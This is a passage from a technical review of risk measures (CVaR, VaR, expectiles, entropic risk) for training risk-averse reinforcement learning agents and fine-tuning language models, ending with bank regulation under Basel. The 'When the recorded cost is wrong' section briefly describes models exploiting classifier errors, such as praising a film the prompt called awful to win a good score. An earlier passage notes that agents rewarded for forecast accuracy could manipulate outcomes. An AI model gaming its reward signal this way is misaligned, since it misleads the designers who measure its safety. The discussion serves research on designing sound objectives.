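The expectile can give a discount for diversification when there is none. The discount disappears if one cost is an exact multiple of the other, so testing perfectly correlated costs would not reveal it. There are few alternatives. Santos and colleagues cite a proof by Steven Kou and Xianhua Peng that the mean and VaR are the only law-invariant monetary measures that are both comonotone additive and elicitable.

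Expectiles are also hard to explain. An owner can understand "the average over the worst 5 percent of trips", but will struggle with a level at which 19 times the expected overrun equals the expected underrun. *What is the best risk measure in practice?* finds too little evidence to justify replacing CVaR with expectiles in every application, partly for these two reasons. For an agent that needs a coherent measure and a simple loss function, expectiles are more attractive than that verdict suggests, because only the people who set the agent's limit need the number to be intuitive.

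### Scoring CVaR together with VaR

In 2016, Tobias Fissler and Johanna Ziegel showed that CVaR has a strictly consistent score if the forecaster must also report VaR. The counterexample above no longer works in that case, because the sure cost has a VaR of 1 and the gamble has a VaR of 0. Their (VaR, CVaR) pairs differ, so Osband's condition does not apply to them.

One such score appears in Coache, Jaimungal and Cartea (2023), in *Conditionally Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. For positive costs, a reported VaR of v and a reported CVaR of c, it amounts to

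S(v, c, z) = log c + (v + max(z − v, 0)/alpha)/c,

apart from terms that do not depend on the report. The expression in brackets comes from the formula of Rockafellar and Uryasev. Its average is lowest when v is the VaR, and that lowest average is the CVaR. With v at its best value, the expected score is log c + CVaR/c, which is lowest at c = CVaR. If costs can be negative, adding a constant to all costs and reports solves the problem.

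For policy B at alpha = 0.05, the honest report is a VaR of 0 and a CVaR of 100:

| Reported VaR | Reported CVaR | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 5.61 |
| 0 | 110 | 5.61 (higher by 0.004) |
| 0 | 200 | 5.80 |
| 0 | 50 | 5.91 |
| 20 | 100 | 5.77 |
| 0 | 5 | 21.61 |

The score penalizes a CVaR forecast of half the true value more than one of twice the true value, which is convenient for safety. But the score also depends on the VaR forecast. A forecaster with the correct CVaR and an incorrect VaR of 20 gets a worse score than one with the correct VaR and a CVaR that is 10 percent too high. An auditor who cares only about CVaR may therefore pick the wrong forecaster.

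*What is the best risk measure in practice?* describes a way to check the two parts separately. The auditor first compares the VaR forecasts by quantile loss, then fixes the VaR and compares forecasts of the average cost beyond it by squared error. This shows which part went wrong, but choosing the best method for each part may not give the best combination.

A weighted average of several CVaRs also has a joint score, but the forecaster must report the VaR at every level involved.

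| Measure | Elicitable | A suitable score |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | yes | squared error |
| VaR | yes | quantile loss |
| Entropic | yes | exp(theta(z − x)) − theta(z − x) |
| Expectile | yes | squared error with unequal weights |
| CVaR | only jointly with VaR | log c + (v + max(z − v, 0)/alpha)/c |
| Entropic value at risk (EVaR) | not on its own | none for EVaR alone |
| Worst case | no | none |

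Strict consistency concerns averages over infinitely many episodes, so the joint score still requires large samples when disasters are rare. As long as a record of policy B contains no disaster, the score with v = 0 is log c, and the lowest estimate scores best. After 50 episodes, a CVaR estimate of 5 therefore has about a 60 percent chance of scoring better than the correct estimate of 100. After 500 episodes, that chance falls below 1 percent, but an estimate of 50 still has about a 26 percent chance of scoring better than the correct one.

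### Testing one forecast and ranking several

An auditor may want to test whether one agent's risk estimates are acceptable, or to rank several agents by how good their estimates are. Carlo Acerbi and Balázs Székely argued in 2014 that elicitability matters only for ranking. A test needs a prediction that could turn out to be false, and CVaR forecasts imply many such predictions.

VaR is easy to test. If the cost varies continuously and the forecasts are right, the cost exceeds the VaR with probability alpha in each episode, independently of the other episodes. In 1,000 episodes at alpha = 0.05, the auditor expects about 50 exceedances and should suspect the forecasts if there are fewer than 36 or more than 64. Clustered exceedances are also suspicious, because they suggest that the agent is ignoring a condition such as the weather.

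A forecaster can pass this test without knowing anything useful. Suppose a cost is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 100, so that its VaR at alpha = 0.05 is 95. A forecaster who reports 0 in a random 5 percent of episodes and 100 in the rest will have the right frequency of exceedances, and they will not cluster. But this forecaster's average quantile loss is 4.75, compared with 2.375 for one who always reports 95.

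Acerbi and Székely's tests for CVaR rely on simulation. In a test of this general type, the auditor generates many artificial records from the agent's model and rejects the model if the real record contains worse losses than nearly all of them. Suppose an agent believes that crossing the rubble destroys the robot with probability 0.001, which implies a CVaR of 10, but it loses five robots in 500 crossings. Fewer than one in 5,000 artificial records would contain five or more losses, so the auditor can reject the estimate without a scoring function.

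*What is the best risk measure in practice?* suggests a shortcut that needs no simulation. It approximates CVaR by the average of the VaRs at alpha, 0.75 alpha, 0.5 alpha and 0.25 alpha, and tests each of these four VaRs. At alpha = 0.05, the approximation gives 3.59 for an exponentially distributed cost with mean 1, compared with a true CVaR of 4.00. For policy B, the approximation gives 0 instead of 100, because the probability of disaster is below the smallest of the four levels. The paper also suggests inspecting the largest losses manually, which is more important than the four tests for a safety-critical agent.

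None of these tests ranks forecasters. Ziegel warns against assuming that a better test statistic means a better method, and suggests that forecasters report their whole predicted distribution instead. Proper scoring rules, which do for distributions what consistent scores do for single estimates, can rank these forecasts and put extra emphasis on the tail. The auditor can also test each forecaster's predictions separately by looking up, for each episode, the predicted probability of a cost no higher than the one observed. If the predictions are right and costs vary continuously, these probabilities are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. This approach suits agents that already learn the distribution of their costs.

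### One extreme record

An auditor's verdict may depend on a single observation. Suppose an agent has recorded 1,000 costs, and the worst 50 average 20, the smallest of them being 15. If the next cost is 10,000, the estimated CVaR at alpha = 0.05 rises from 20 to about 220, while the estimated VaR stays near 15.

In 2010, Rama Cont, Romain Deguest and Giacomo Scandolo used this kind of sensitivity to define robustness, and showed that it conflicts with subadditivity. For example, spectral measures estimate risk as a weighted average of the recorded costs, and they are subadditive only if the weights never fall as the costs rise. The largest of n costs then has a weight of at least 1/n, so if it is large enough, it can move the estimate by any amount. This is true even of the mean. VaR avoids this because it gives the largest costs no weight. Cont and his coauthors concluded that designers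 should reconsider whether they need subadditivity.

Their argument is strong if the 10,000 comes from a faulty sensor, but if it comes from a real accident, an estimate that hardly changes gives almost no weight to the most important record in the data. *What is the best risk measure in practice?* makes a similar point about insurance, where large claims are real and insurers may even record them more accurately than small ones. It argues for a weaker kind of robustness, which requires only that small measurement errors have small effects. VaR, CVaR and expectiles all meet this requirement. For example, if no recorded cost is off by more than 1, monotonicity and translation invariance ensure that the estimated risk is off by at most 1.

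Someone should check extreme records for sensor faults before the agent learns from them. Using VaR to guard against faulty sensors would also discard real disasters.

### Training a critic

Many reinforcement learning agents have two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates future cost from each state. The critic is usually a neural network, which needs a loss function for training. To estimate the mean, designers use the squared error between the critic's estimate and the cost that follows. To estimate nested CVaR, earlier methods simulated many possible next steps from every state visited and averaged the worst outcomes. This is slow, and it is impossible when the data come from patients or markets, because nobody can return them to the same state to sample again.

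Coache and colleagues train the critic with the joint score instead, so one observed next step per state is enough. One network estimates the VaR and a second estimates the gap between VaR and CVaR, which the design keeps from going negative. The two are scored against

cost of the step + estimated risk of the next state,

where the last term comes from an older copy of the critic that changes only occasionally, to keep training stable. The actor then learns only from steps whose outcome exceeds the estimated VaR. At alpha = 0.05 that is about one step in twenty, so the method increases the actor's batch of episodes twentyfold.

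In a small trading problem with five decisions, this agent learned nearly the same policy as one trained with simulated next steps, in about half the time. Coache and colleagues attribute the policies' differences at extreme prices to how rarely those prices occurred in training. They also prove that large enough networks can approximate the true risk to any accuracy, but the proof does not guarantee that training will find such a network.

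Zhang and Godin (2026), in *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures*, tried the approach on a much longer task. Their agent has sold an option on four bank stocks and trades the stocks daily for a year to offset its possible losses. They compared six joint scores, including the logarithmic one above. All six are strictly consistent, so with unlimited data and perfect training they would give the same estimate. In practice they did not. For two of the trained agents, Zhang and Godin obtained a second estimate of the nested CVaR at alpha = 0.05 by simulating next steps:

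| Score used in training | Critic's own estimate | Estimate from simulated next steps |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 137.47 | 150.20 |
| Rational | 108.21 | 153.82 |

The critics understated the first agent's risk by about 8 percent and the second's by about 30 percent. An auditor who relied on the critics' figures would have preferred the second agent by a wide margin, although it was slightly riskier in simulation.

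The shape of the scores helps explain the difference. When the risk estimate is large, the correction for a given error shrinks with the square of the estimate under the logarithmic score and with its cube under the rational score. Zhang and Godin counteract this shrinkage by subtracting constants from the estimates during training. Because of translation invariance, these shifts leave the best actions unchanged. Training diverged without the shifts, and also when they kept the shifts but used a single network for all time steps.

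The better estimates did not always come with better hedging. When the agents trained at alpha = 0.05, the CVaR of their final losses at that level was 4.89 with the logarithmic score and 5.32 with the rational one. At alpha = 0.01, it was 8.92 with the logarithmic score and 7.13 with the rational one. Zhang and Godin suggest that a few extreme samples destabilize the logarithmic score when alpha is very small. But the rational score also did better at alpha = 0.075, which is larger than both, and all runs shared one random seed, so a designer should try several scores instead of relying on this pattern.

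Rewarding the actor for a good score would be a mistake, because the theory of scoring assumes that forecasters cannot influence the outcome, and an agent can. Even a perfect forecast of the mean has an expected squared error equal to the variance, so an agent rewarded for accurate forecasts would gain by making its costs more predictable, even if it had to waste fuel in episodes that would otherwise have cost less than forecast. Coache and colleagues avoid this by using the score only to train the critic.

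A nested estimate does not predict the total cost of an episode, and in Zhang and Godin's experiments it was several times the static CVaR of that total. An auditor can instead check the estimate one step at a time, but the "outcome" of each step then includes the critic's own estimate for the next state. If that estimate is too low, a correspondingly low estimate for the current state will score well. Only the last step's outcome consists entirely of real costs, so the audit has to start there and work backwards.

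## What risk-averse training has achieved in experiments

Experiments have shown that an agent trained on CVaR can learn to avoid rare, large losses that an agent trained on the mean accepts. They also show that an agent trained on CVaR in the usual way sometimes learns nothing, and much of the research has tried to fix this. Few experiments compare CVaR with any measure other than the mean, so the evidence offers limited guidance on which measure to choose.

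### Learning from the worst episodes

Agents that have no model for exact planning often learn by policy gradient, which adjusts the parameters of a neural network so that actions become more or less likely according to the costs that followed them. To minimize CVaR, the agent repeats three steps:

1. Run N episodes with the current policy and record the total cost Z_i of each.
2. Keep the worst fraction alpha of the episodes, and take the lowest cost among them as an estimate v of the VaR.
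3. Make the actions in those episodes less likely, in proportion to Z_i − v.

The estimated gradient is

(1/(alpha N)) Σ (Z_i − v) Σ ∇ log π(a_t | s_t).

The outer sum runs over the worst episodes and the inner sum over their steps. π(a_t | s_t) is the probability that the policy picks action a_t in state s_t, and ∇ is the derivative with respect to the network's parameters. The agent moves its parameters slightly against this gradient. The estimate follows from Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula for CVaR. Since the VaR minimizes that formula, a small change in v has almost no effect on its value, so the gradient only needs to account for the policy's effect on the excess over v.

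Suppose alpha is 0.05 and the rescue robot crosses the rubble in nearly all of 400 episodes. About four crossings destroy it. The worst 20 episodes are those four and 16 others with zero loss, so v is 0 and only those four of the 400 episodes influence the update.

### Blindness to success

In *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues identified a worse problem, which they named "blindness to success". They demonstrated it in a maze where each step carries a penalty of 1, up to a total of 32, and reaching the target earns a reward of 16. The short route passes a zone where, in 20 percent of episodes, a guard demands an exponentially distributed payment with a mean of 32. The expected payment on the short route is only 6.4, but over the worst 5 percent of trips it averages about 76. An agent that minimizes CVaR at alpha = 0.05 should therefore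 take the long route.

An untrained agent mostly wanders. In one test, as many as 90 percent of episodes reached neither the target nor the guard, and each of these cost exactly 32. If the worst 20 of 400 episodes all cost 32, then v is 32, Z_i − v is zero for each of them, and the policy does not change. During training, the agent took the long route in up to half of the episodes in a batch, but it never learned from these successes because none were among the worst 5 percent.

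A larger batch does not help. Greenberg and colleagues prove that if a fraction beta of episodes shares the worst cost, and beta exceeds alpha, the probability of escaping within n updates is at most

n exp(−2N(beta − alpha)²).

With beta = 0.25, alpha = 0.05 and N = 400, the agent has less than a one in ten million chance of escaping within a million updates. To escape, it would need a batch in which fewer than 5 percent of episodes have the worst cost, when the expected share is 25 percent.

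The problem lies in CVaR itself as well as in its estimate. As long as more than a fraction alpha of episodes share the worst cost, CVaR equals that cost, and small improvements to the policy do not lower it. They do lower the entropic measure, because every episode contributes to its average, although successful episodes contribute very little when theta is large.

### Four ways to train on CVaR

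Greenberg and colleagues combined two remedies. They delayed risk aversion by lowering alpha steadily from 1 to its target over the first 80 percent of training. They also learned which conditions led to the worst outcomes and used importance sampling to generate them more often. In the maze, the agent learned the short route with the delay alone, and it remained blind to successful strategies with the adjusted sampling alone. With both, it learned the long route.

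The combined method was also tested on two other tasks. In a driving game, the agent follows an erratic car that brakes hard in about 4 percent of episodes. At alpha = 0.01, the combined method lowered CVaR by 28 percent compared with the baselines, while the standard CVaR gradient produced a higher CVaR than training on the mean did. In the other task, the agent rents servers to handle user requests. The standard CVaR agent kept eight servers running all the time, while the agent trained with the combined method normally ran five and added more at peaks. The combined method requires some control over the training conditions, which is possible in a simulator but usually not in a hospital.

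Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization*, avoid that requirement. Their agent mixes two policies,

π(a | s) = w(s) π′(a | s) + (1 − w(s)) π_n(a | s),

where π_n minimizes the mean cost, π′ is free to be cautious, and the weight w(s) depends on the state. The agent can use every episode to improve π_n, which also leads it towards successes that lift it off the plateau. In two simulated walking tasks with random noise on one side of the starting point, the standard CVaR gradient left the robot near the start, while the mixture learned to walk away from the noise. The method suits tasks in which caution matters only in some states, such as driving on a road that is usually empty.

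*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, January 2026) adds a gradient for the VaRs at all levels below alpha to the gradient for CVaR. CVaR is the average of these VaRs, so both gradients aim at the same quantity. Because VaR can be optimized step by step, an agent can learn about it from every episode. The added gradient is therefore meant to speed up learning without changing the objective. There is no proof yet that the VaR part converges from an arbitrary start.

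The experiments compared the new method with four other ways of training on CVaR and with training on the mean, using ten training runs per method in a maze, a lunar landing game and a pendulum-balancing task. In the maze, the standard CVaR gradient failed. Return capping, which raises every cost below a fixed VaR to that VaR and then minimizes the mean, found the long route in only some of its runs, while the new method found it quickly and consistently. In the landing game, only the new method learned to land almost always on the safe side, and the mixture policy was barely better than the standard gradient.

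The danger in these three tasks is symmetric noise, which is as likely to bring a gain as a loss. In the maze, the risky square adds noise with a standard deviation of 30, while the detour takes only a few extra steps. VaR, CVaR and the entropic measure would all favor the detour at ordinary settings. A designer who has already chosen CVaR can therefore use the results to pick an algorithm, but they do not support choosing CVaR over VaR or the entropic measure.

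Exploration can also fail when CVaR is a limit instead of the objective. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) trains several critics and uses their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. While collecting data, the agent leans towards actions that might bring high rewards and might have a low CVaR. In the paper's version of the guarded maze, the short route costs 2 without a guard and 20 with one, the long route always costs 4, and the CVaR limit is 5. With a 15 percent chance of a guard, the short route has a mean cost of 4.7 but a CVaR of 20 at alpha = 0.05. An ordinary CVaR-limited agent found the long route in six of ten runs, and the optimistic one found it in all ten. With a 10 percent chance of a guard, the figures were three and eight. An extra reward in one corner helped the agents by encouraging them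 to explore the long route.

### Comparisons between measures

To choose between measures, a designer needs experiments that train agents with different measures on the same task. Most of the available ones compare CVaR with the mean. In McCarthy and colleagues' maze, agents with a limit on mean cost took the short route in every run, as they should. They also tested agents that controlled the temperature of a building during random power cuts, with a limit of 720 on the cost of discomfort:

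| Limit placed on | Reward | Mean cost | CVaR, alpha = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −606 | 773 | 861 |
| CVaR | −1,418 | 623 | 700 |
| CVaR, with optimistic exploration | −1,299 | 630 | 703 |

Limiting CVaR instead of the mean reduced the tail cost by almost a fifth but more than doubled the loss on the agent's other goal, saving electricity. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the agent with a limit on the mean exceeded that limit. Part of its high tail cost therefore comes from unsuccessful training rather than from the choice of the mean.

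*Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control* (Enwerem, Puranic and colleagues, 2025) compares a penalty on the CVaR of safety violations with a penalty on their mean. A simulated robot drives to a series of goals while avoiding obstacles and restricted areas, and estimates the distribution of its future costs by quantile regression. Over 100 test episodes, it reached 448 goals with the CVaR penalty, 329 with the mean penalty and 239 with neither. The average violation cost was 0.05, 0.06 and 0.05 respectively, so the CVaR penalty helped the robot reach more goals but made it little safer.

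Even the extra success is hard to attribute to CVaR. The results for alpha = 0.1 and alpha = 0.05 are identical to the last published digit. The penalty in the published loss function also depends only on stored costs, so as written it has no gradient with respect to the network's parameters.

Markowitz, Chau and Wang (2021), in *Deep CPT-RL*, went beyond the mean and CVaR. Their third objective came from cumulative prospect theory (CPT), a model of human choice that treats gains and losses differently and gives extra weight to rare outcomes. A simulated robot had to cross a space with ten moving pedestrians who could not see it. The table gives the results of 5,000 test runs, with rewards converted to costs:

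| Trained on | Mean cost | VaR, alpha = 0.01 | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.418 | 0.172 | 29.4% |
| CVaR, alpha = 0.25 | −0.262 | 0.029 | 2.8% |
| CPT | −0.432 | 0.085 | 34.3% |

The CVaR agent had the best tail results but almost never reached its goal. This is limited evidence against CVaR, because Markowitz and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a network that had first learned to minimize the mean, and used a rough estimate of the gradient. The agent trained on the mean did not achieve the lowest mean cost, so the training had not found the best policies. The CPT agent also benefited from a reference point that the designers had fitted to the task, roughly halfway to the goal. With 11 to 15 pedestrians, its VaR at alpha = 0.01 was worse than that of the agent trained on the mean, 0.123 against 0.066.

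None of these experiments includes an agent trained on the entropic measure or an expectile, so the case for or against those measures still rests mainly on theory and on small planning problems, such as those Hau and colleagues used to test RASR.

### Language models

For a language model, an episode is one answer and each action adds a word or part of a word. The cost usually comes from another model that scores the finished answer. Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to continue film reviews positively and online comments politely. The cost was a classifier's negativity or toxicity score. They first trained on all the answers in each batch, then gradually restricted training to the worst ones, much as Greenberg and colleagues had done.

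On the most negative film reviews, the average cost was 1.16 after ordinary training on the mean and 0.44 after risk-averse training. This difference is not much larger than the standard deviations between training runs, which were 0.37 and 0.51. On toxic comments, the cost fell by less but more consistently, from −1.69 to −2.06 in one dataset and from −2.56 to −2.83 in another. For GPT-J, a model about fifty times larger, the cost on negative reviews fell from 1.51 to 1.11 in a single run.

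Here "worst" refers to the hardest prompts. The result does not show that the worst of many answers to the same prompt improved.

When Chaudhary and colleagues lowered alpha from 0.4 to 0.2, average performance improved, with the average cost over all film reviews falling from −1.57 to −1.76. This is plausible because the hardest prompts leave the most room for improvement. But perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a given text, rose from 46.3 to 48.6.

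*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* measures the tail differently, by calculating CVaR over many answers to each prompt and then averaging over prompts. The paper includes a useful comparison of models trained at alpha = 0.1, which is strongly risk-averse, and at alpha = 0.9, which is close to the mean. The costs are a harm score, the probability that a classifier does not rate a review as positive, and the probability that it rates a text as toxic:

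| Cost | CVaR at 0.2, trained at 0.1 | CVaR at 0.2, trained at 0.9 | CVaR at 0.8, trained at 0.1 | CVaR at 0.8, trained at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | −8.48 | −5.57 | −9.14 | −8.74 |
| Negative review | 0.34 | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Toxicity | 0.105 | 0.292 | 0.086 | 0.094 |

Risk-averse training improved the tail in all three tasks. Near the average, it did worse only on film reviews, by less than the standard deviation of about 0.25. The model had 70 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Telling an untrained model in the prompt how cautious to be had much less effect.

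None of the three scores measures helpfulness, so the experiment cannot show whether the model became less useful. Chittepu and colleagues, who did examine helpfulness, compare the trained model with a reference model and penalize it if it exceeds any level of harm more often than the reference does. If a model fully meets this condition, every monotone, law-invariant risk measure assigns it no more risk than the reference, so the designer does not have to choose among these measures. They report that this training makes the model more robust to safety violations than limiting average harm does, and that its helpfulness is competitive.

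Other work limits a different kind of risk or avoids retraining. *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (2025) applies nested CVaR or entropic risk to preference data, which are pairs of answers labelled with the one people preferred. It treats the model's drift from its starting point as the risk to limit, and acknowledges that this may not be fully effective against harmful or toxic content. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) controls the CVaR of harmful outputs without retraining. Its guarantees hold for finite samples and require no assumptions about the language model.

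### When the recorded cost is wrong

A risk measure depends only on the costs the agent records. If a classifier gives a dangerous medical answer a cost of 0, that answer adds nothing to the mean, the CVaR or even the worst case. An agent trained to lower any of these measures has no reason to avoid the answer, and may give it more often if the safer alternatives have a recorded cost. The axioms for risk measures don't prevent this, because they constrain how costs are evaluated and don't require the costs to be accurate.

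False alarms are different, because the choice of measure determines how much damage they do. Suppose harmless answers normally cost 0, but the classifier wrongly gives one in 10,000 a cost of 1,000. The mean rises by 0.1, CVaR at alpha = 0.05 by 2, and the entropic measure at theta = 0.01 by about 116. For CVaR there is a general limit:

|CVaR(recorded cost) − CVaR(true cost)| ≤ E[|error|]/alpha.

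CVaR never multiplies a probability by more than 1/alpha. The entropic measure has no comparable limit, so using it with costs from a learned model is risky unless the designer caps those costs.

Ordinary noise in the classifier also inflates CVaR. Suppose the true cost and the classifier's error are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The errors don't change the mean, but at alpha = 0.05 they raise the CVaR from 2.06 to 2.92. The answers with the worst recorded costs have an average true cost of only 1.46, so error accounts for half of their average recorded cost. An agent that trains on these answers will partly learn to avoid answers whose costs the classifier overestimates.

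A yes-or-no classifier can also stop the training. If it flags more than a fraction alpha of answers, the worst alpha fraction all have the same cost, so the CVaR gradient is zero. Too many false alarms can therefore cause the same blindness as in the maze.

There is little experimental evidence on this question. Markowitz and colleagues' crowd experiment suggests how a poorly designed cost function can mislead a risk-averse agent. Their robot incurred a cost of 0.02 per step and received a reward of up to 1 for progress. A collision ended the episode but carried no separate penalty. A robot that crashed at once therefore had a cost near 0, while one that spent 30 steps dodging people without getting closer had a cost of 0.6. The CVaR agent's episodes lasted 8.6 steps on average, compared with 10.3 for the agent trained on the mean and 11.5 for the one trained on CPT. The CVaR agent may have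 learned to avoid slow episodes more than collisions, but Markowitz and colleagues did not test that explanation.

In one example from Chaudhary and colleagues, the prompt calls a film awful and its plot stupid, then breaks off at "The acting". The risk-averse model continues "was fantastic and I loved", getting a good score from the classifier by contradicting the review. Perplexity does not reveal this because Chaudhary and colleagues calculated it on a fixed set of texts, not on what the model wrote.

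*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning* warns that models may exploit errors in the learned cost. It reports a partial check in which Gemma 4, a language model not used in the training, judged the safety of the answers. On the harm task, Gemma 4 never preferred the untrained model to the risk-conditioned one, so the improvement was not limited to the original classifier's scores. But the check did not include a model trained on the mean, so it cannot show whether emphasizing the tail made errors in the cost more harmful.

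None of these experiments isolates that effect. A direct test would train one model on the mean and another on CVaR, using the same imperfect classifier, then have people judge the worst answers from each. If the CVaR model improved much more on the classifier's scores than on the human ones, and this gap was smaller for the model trained on the mean, tail weighting would be the likely cause. Until that test is done, a designer who trains on CVaR should have people check a sample of the worst-scoring answers for false alarms and a random sample of the rest for harms the classifier missed.

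## What banks learned about measuring risk

Banks have worked under regulated risk measures since the 1990s, with far more money at stake than in any experiment on learning agents. Supervisors first chose VaR and later replaced it with CVaR, which they call expected shortfall. But the losses that prompted the change also had causes that no risk measure can remove. Banks had estimated risk from calm years, and many tried to sell the same assets at once when prices fell.

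### From VaR to expected shortfall

The Basel Committee, a forum of bank supervisors from more than twenty countries, sets international standards for bank capital. In 1996 it chose VaR as the basis for the capital that banks must hold against trading losses. According to *The Emperor has no Clothes* (Daníelsson, 2001), VaR is appealing because it does not require any particular distribution, is fairly easy to calculate and makes sense to non-experts.

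The rules required a 99 percent VaR (alpha = 0.01) over ten days. A year of data contains only 25 separate ten-day periods, too few to estimate a one-in-a-hundred loss. Most banks therefore calculated VaR for one day and multiplied it by the square root of 10, about 3.2. This shortcut assumes that daily returns are independent and normally distributed with constant volatility, but real returns meet none of these assumptions. Daníelsson thinks a factor half or twice as large is just as plausible. A designer who measures an agent's risk for one step and scales it up to an episode could also use the wrong factor. For example, if ten steps always go wrong together, the right factor is 10 rather than 3.2.

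In the 2008 financial crisis, banks' required capital was too small to absorb their trading losses. As a stopgap, the Basel Committee added a second VaR in 2009, calculated from a period of market stress. The Committee first proposed replacing VaR with CVaR in *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2012). A second paper with the same title (2013) gives the level as 97.5 percent, or alpha = 0.025. The Committee adopted the change in January 2016 to make sure that capital covered tail risk (Basel Committee, 2016).

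In the 2013 paper, the Committee criticized the old rules for missing tail risk and even encouraging banks to take it. It also criticized the use of recent price data, which had kept capital low before the crisis and driven it up during it, and the ten-day horizon, because banks had been unable to sell some positions for much longer than that. Only the criticism about tail risk bears on the choice between VaR and CVaR, because a CVaR calculated from the same data over the same ten days would have had the other two faults.

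The Committee chose the new level to cover about as much risk as the old one. For a normally distributed cost, VaR at alpha = 0.01 is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, and CVaR at alpha = 0.025 is 2.34. For a heavy-tailed cost (Student's t with three degrees of freedom), CVaR is about 11 percent higher than VaR at these levels. By contrast, using data from a period when prices were twice as volatile roughly doubles both measures. The choice of measure matters much more for rare, large losses, as the rescue robot example showed.

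The Committee changed the data too. Under the 2013 proposal, a bank looks for the twelve months, in a record going back at least to 2005, that would have been worst for its present portfolio. Some of the prices it needs have no record that long, so it calculates the stressed risk from a reduced set of prices and scales the result up:

CVaR for capital = stressed CVaR (reduced set) × current CVaR (full set)/current CVaR (reduced set).

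If these three figures are 30, 12 and 10, the result is 36. The scaling assumes that the missing prices add the same proportion of risk in a crisis as they do today, which is doubtful for assets that people trade only in good times.

The Committee also expected CVaR at the new level to be more stable than the old VaR and often less sensitive to outliers. But in the earlier example, one extreme record moved CVaR far more than VaR.

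Academics had favored CVaR partly because it always rewards diversification, but the Committee limited how much banks could benefit from this. Correlations estimated in normal times can break down in a crisis, so the 2013 proposal averages the CVaR of the whole bank with the sum of the separate CVaRs for interest rates, shares and other types of risk. If the first is 60 and the sum is 100, the bank must use 80. Where a bank has too little data to model a risk, it must hold capital against a stress scenario instead.

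The rollout is still incomplete in December 2026. The Committee first planned to start in 2019, then postponed the date to 2022 (Basel Committee, *The market risk framework*, 2019). Some banks already follow the new rules, which the industry calls FRTB after the title of the review. Of these, the Bank of Montreal and UBS chose the standardized approach over their own models (Wood, *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve*, 2026). The US proposal had no deadline in May (Bautzer and Wilkes, *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*, 2026). In June the European Commission announced a three-year delay to see what the US and Britain would do (Reuters, *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards*, 2026). Risk managers expect the latest reforms to increase the use of banks' own models only slightly (Wilkes, *FRTB revamp won’t restore models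 to past glory, risk managers say*, 2026). So ten years after the Committee adopted expected shortfall, there is little experience of how it performs as a regulatory measure.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Daníelsson tested how well common models forecast VaR for shares, bonds, currencies and commodities during the 1990s, with about 2,500 daily forecasts for each series. Each model used the previous 300, 1,000 or 2,000 days to forecast the next day's VaR, mostly at alpha = 0.01. Daníelsson divided the number of days on which the loss exceeded VaR by the number expected, which is about 25 at alpha = 0.01. A ratio above 1 means the model underestimated risk.

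Two of the models were versions of GARCH, in which volatility rises and falls with recent price movements. Historical simulation simply reads VaR off the list of past returns, and the fourth method used extreme value theory. With 1,000 days of data, the ratios were:

| Series | GARCH, normal | GARCH, Student's t | Historical simulation | Extreme value theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | 1.27 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
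| US bonds | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Oil | 1.67 | 1.30 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Hang Seng | 1.90 | 1.29 | 1.17 | 1.21 |
| Microsoft | 1.98 | 1.60 | 1.84 | 1.74 |
| Pound/dollar | 1.85 | 1.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

Across all three lengths of data, the ratio for normal GARCH ran from 0.37 for bonds to 2.25 for Microsoft. (The 2.25 is from the paper's table, although its text gives 2.18 as the highest value.) On the S&P 500, the same model's ratio was 1.46 with 300 days of data and 0.91 with 2,000. Across all four models, the ratios for that index ran from 0.67 to 1.46.

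Daníelsson counts a ratio between 0.8 and 1.2 as acceptable. This test is strict, because even a perfect model's ratio would fall outside that range about a quarter of the time by chance. But only 18 of the 72 published ratios fall inside it, whereas perfect models would average about 53. Chance can't explain that shortfall, or the 56 breaches for Microsoft where 25 were expected.

The best model also depended on alpha. Normal GARCH generally did best at alpha = 0.05 and extreme value theory at alpha = 0.001, so a model that passes a test at one level may fail at another.

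The forecasts also fluctuated widely. For the S&P 500, normal GARCH with 300 days of data gave VaRs between 1.05 and 7.52 percent. The worst fall of the decade was 7.11 percent, so at one point the model predicted a larger fall than that once every hundred days. In Hong Kong in late 1997, an 18 percent gain contributed most to the swings in a GARCH forecast, because the model treats gains and losses alike.

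These were off-the-shelf models, and Daníelsson acknowledges that a skilled risk manager could build a better one for a particular asset. But the survey tested one asset at a time, which is easier than a bank's task. A bank also needs the correlations between assets, and these change when markets fall. Daníelsson cites a study in which the correlation between the US and German markets was 0.09 in months when both rose and 0.52 in months when both fell. If returns followed a normal distribution, the two figures would be about the same.

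*Blame the Models* (Daníelsson, 2008) calculated VaR for $1,000 of IBM shares on a single day, using five common methods and three lengths of data, and got results from $17.70 to $32.60. Historical simulation gave $17.70 with four years of data and $29.90 with ten. The shorter record began in 2004, so it left out the market falls of 2000 to 2002.

### Why a 99 percent VaR says little about ruin

A bank with a perfect model should have losses above its daily 99 percent VaR two or three times a year, since a year has about 250 trading days. Such losses are a normal part of business, but regulators want to prevent bankruptcies and the collapse of the banking system. If a bank may have at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of ruin each year, its daily chance of ruin must be at most about one in 250,000, which is 2,500 times rarer than a breach of VaR. Daníelsson suspects that regulators chose 99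 percent because more extreme levels seemed too hard to model.

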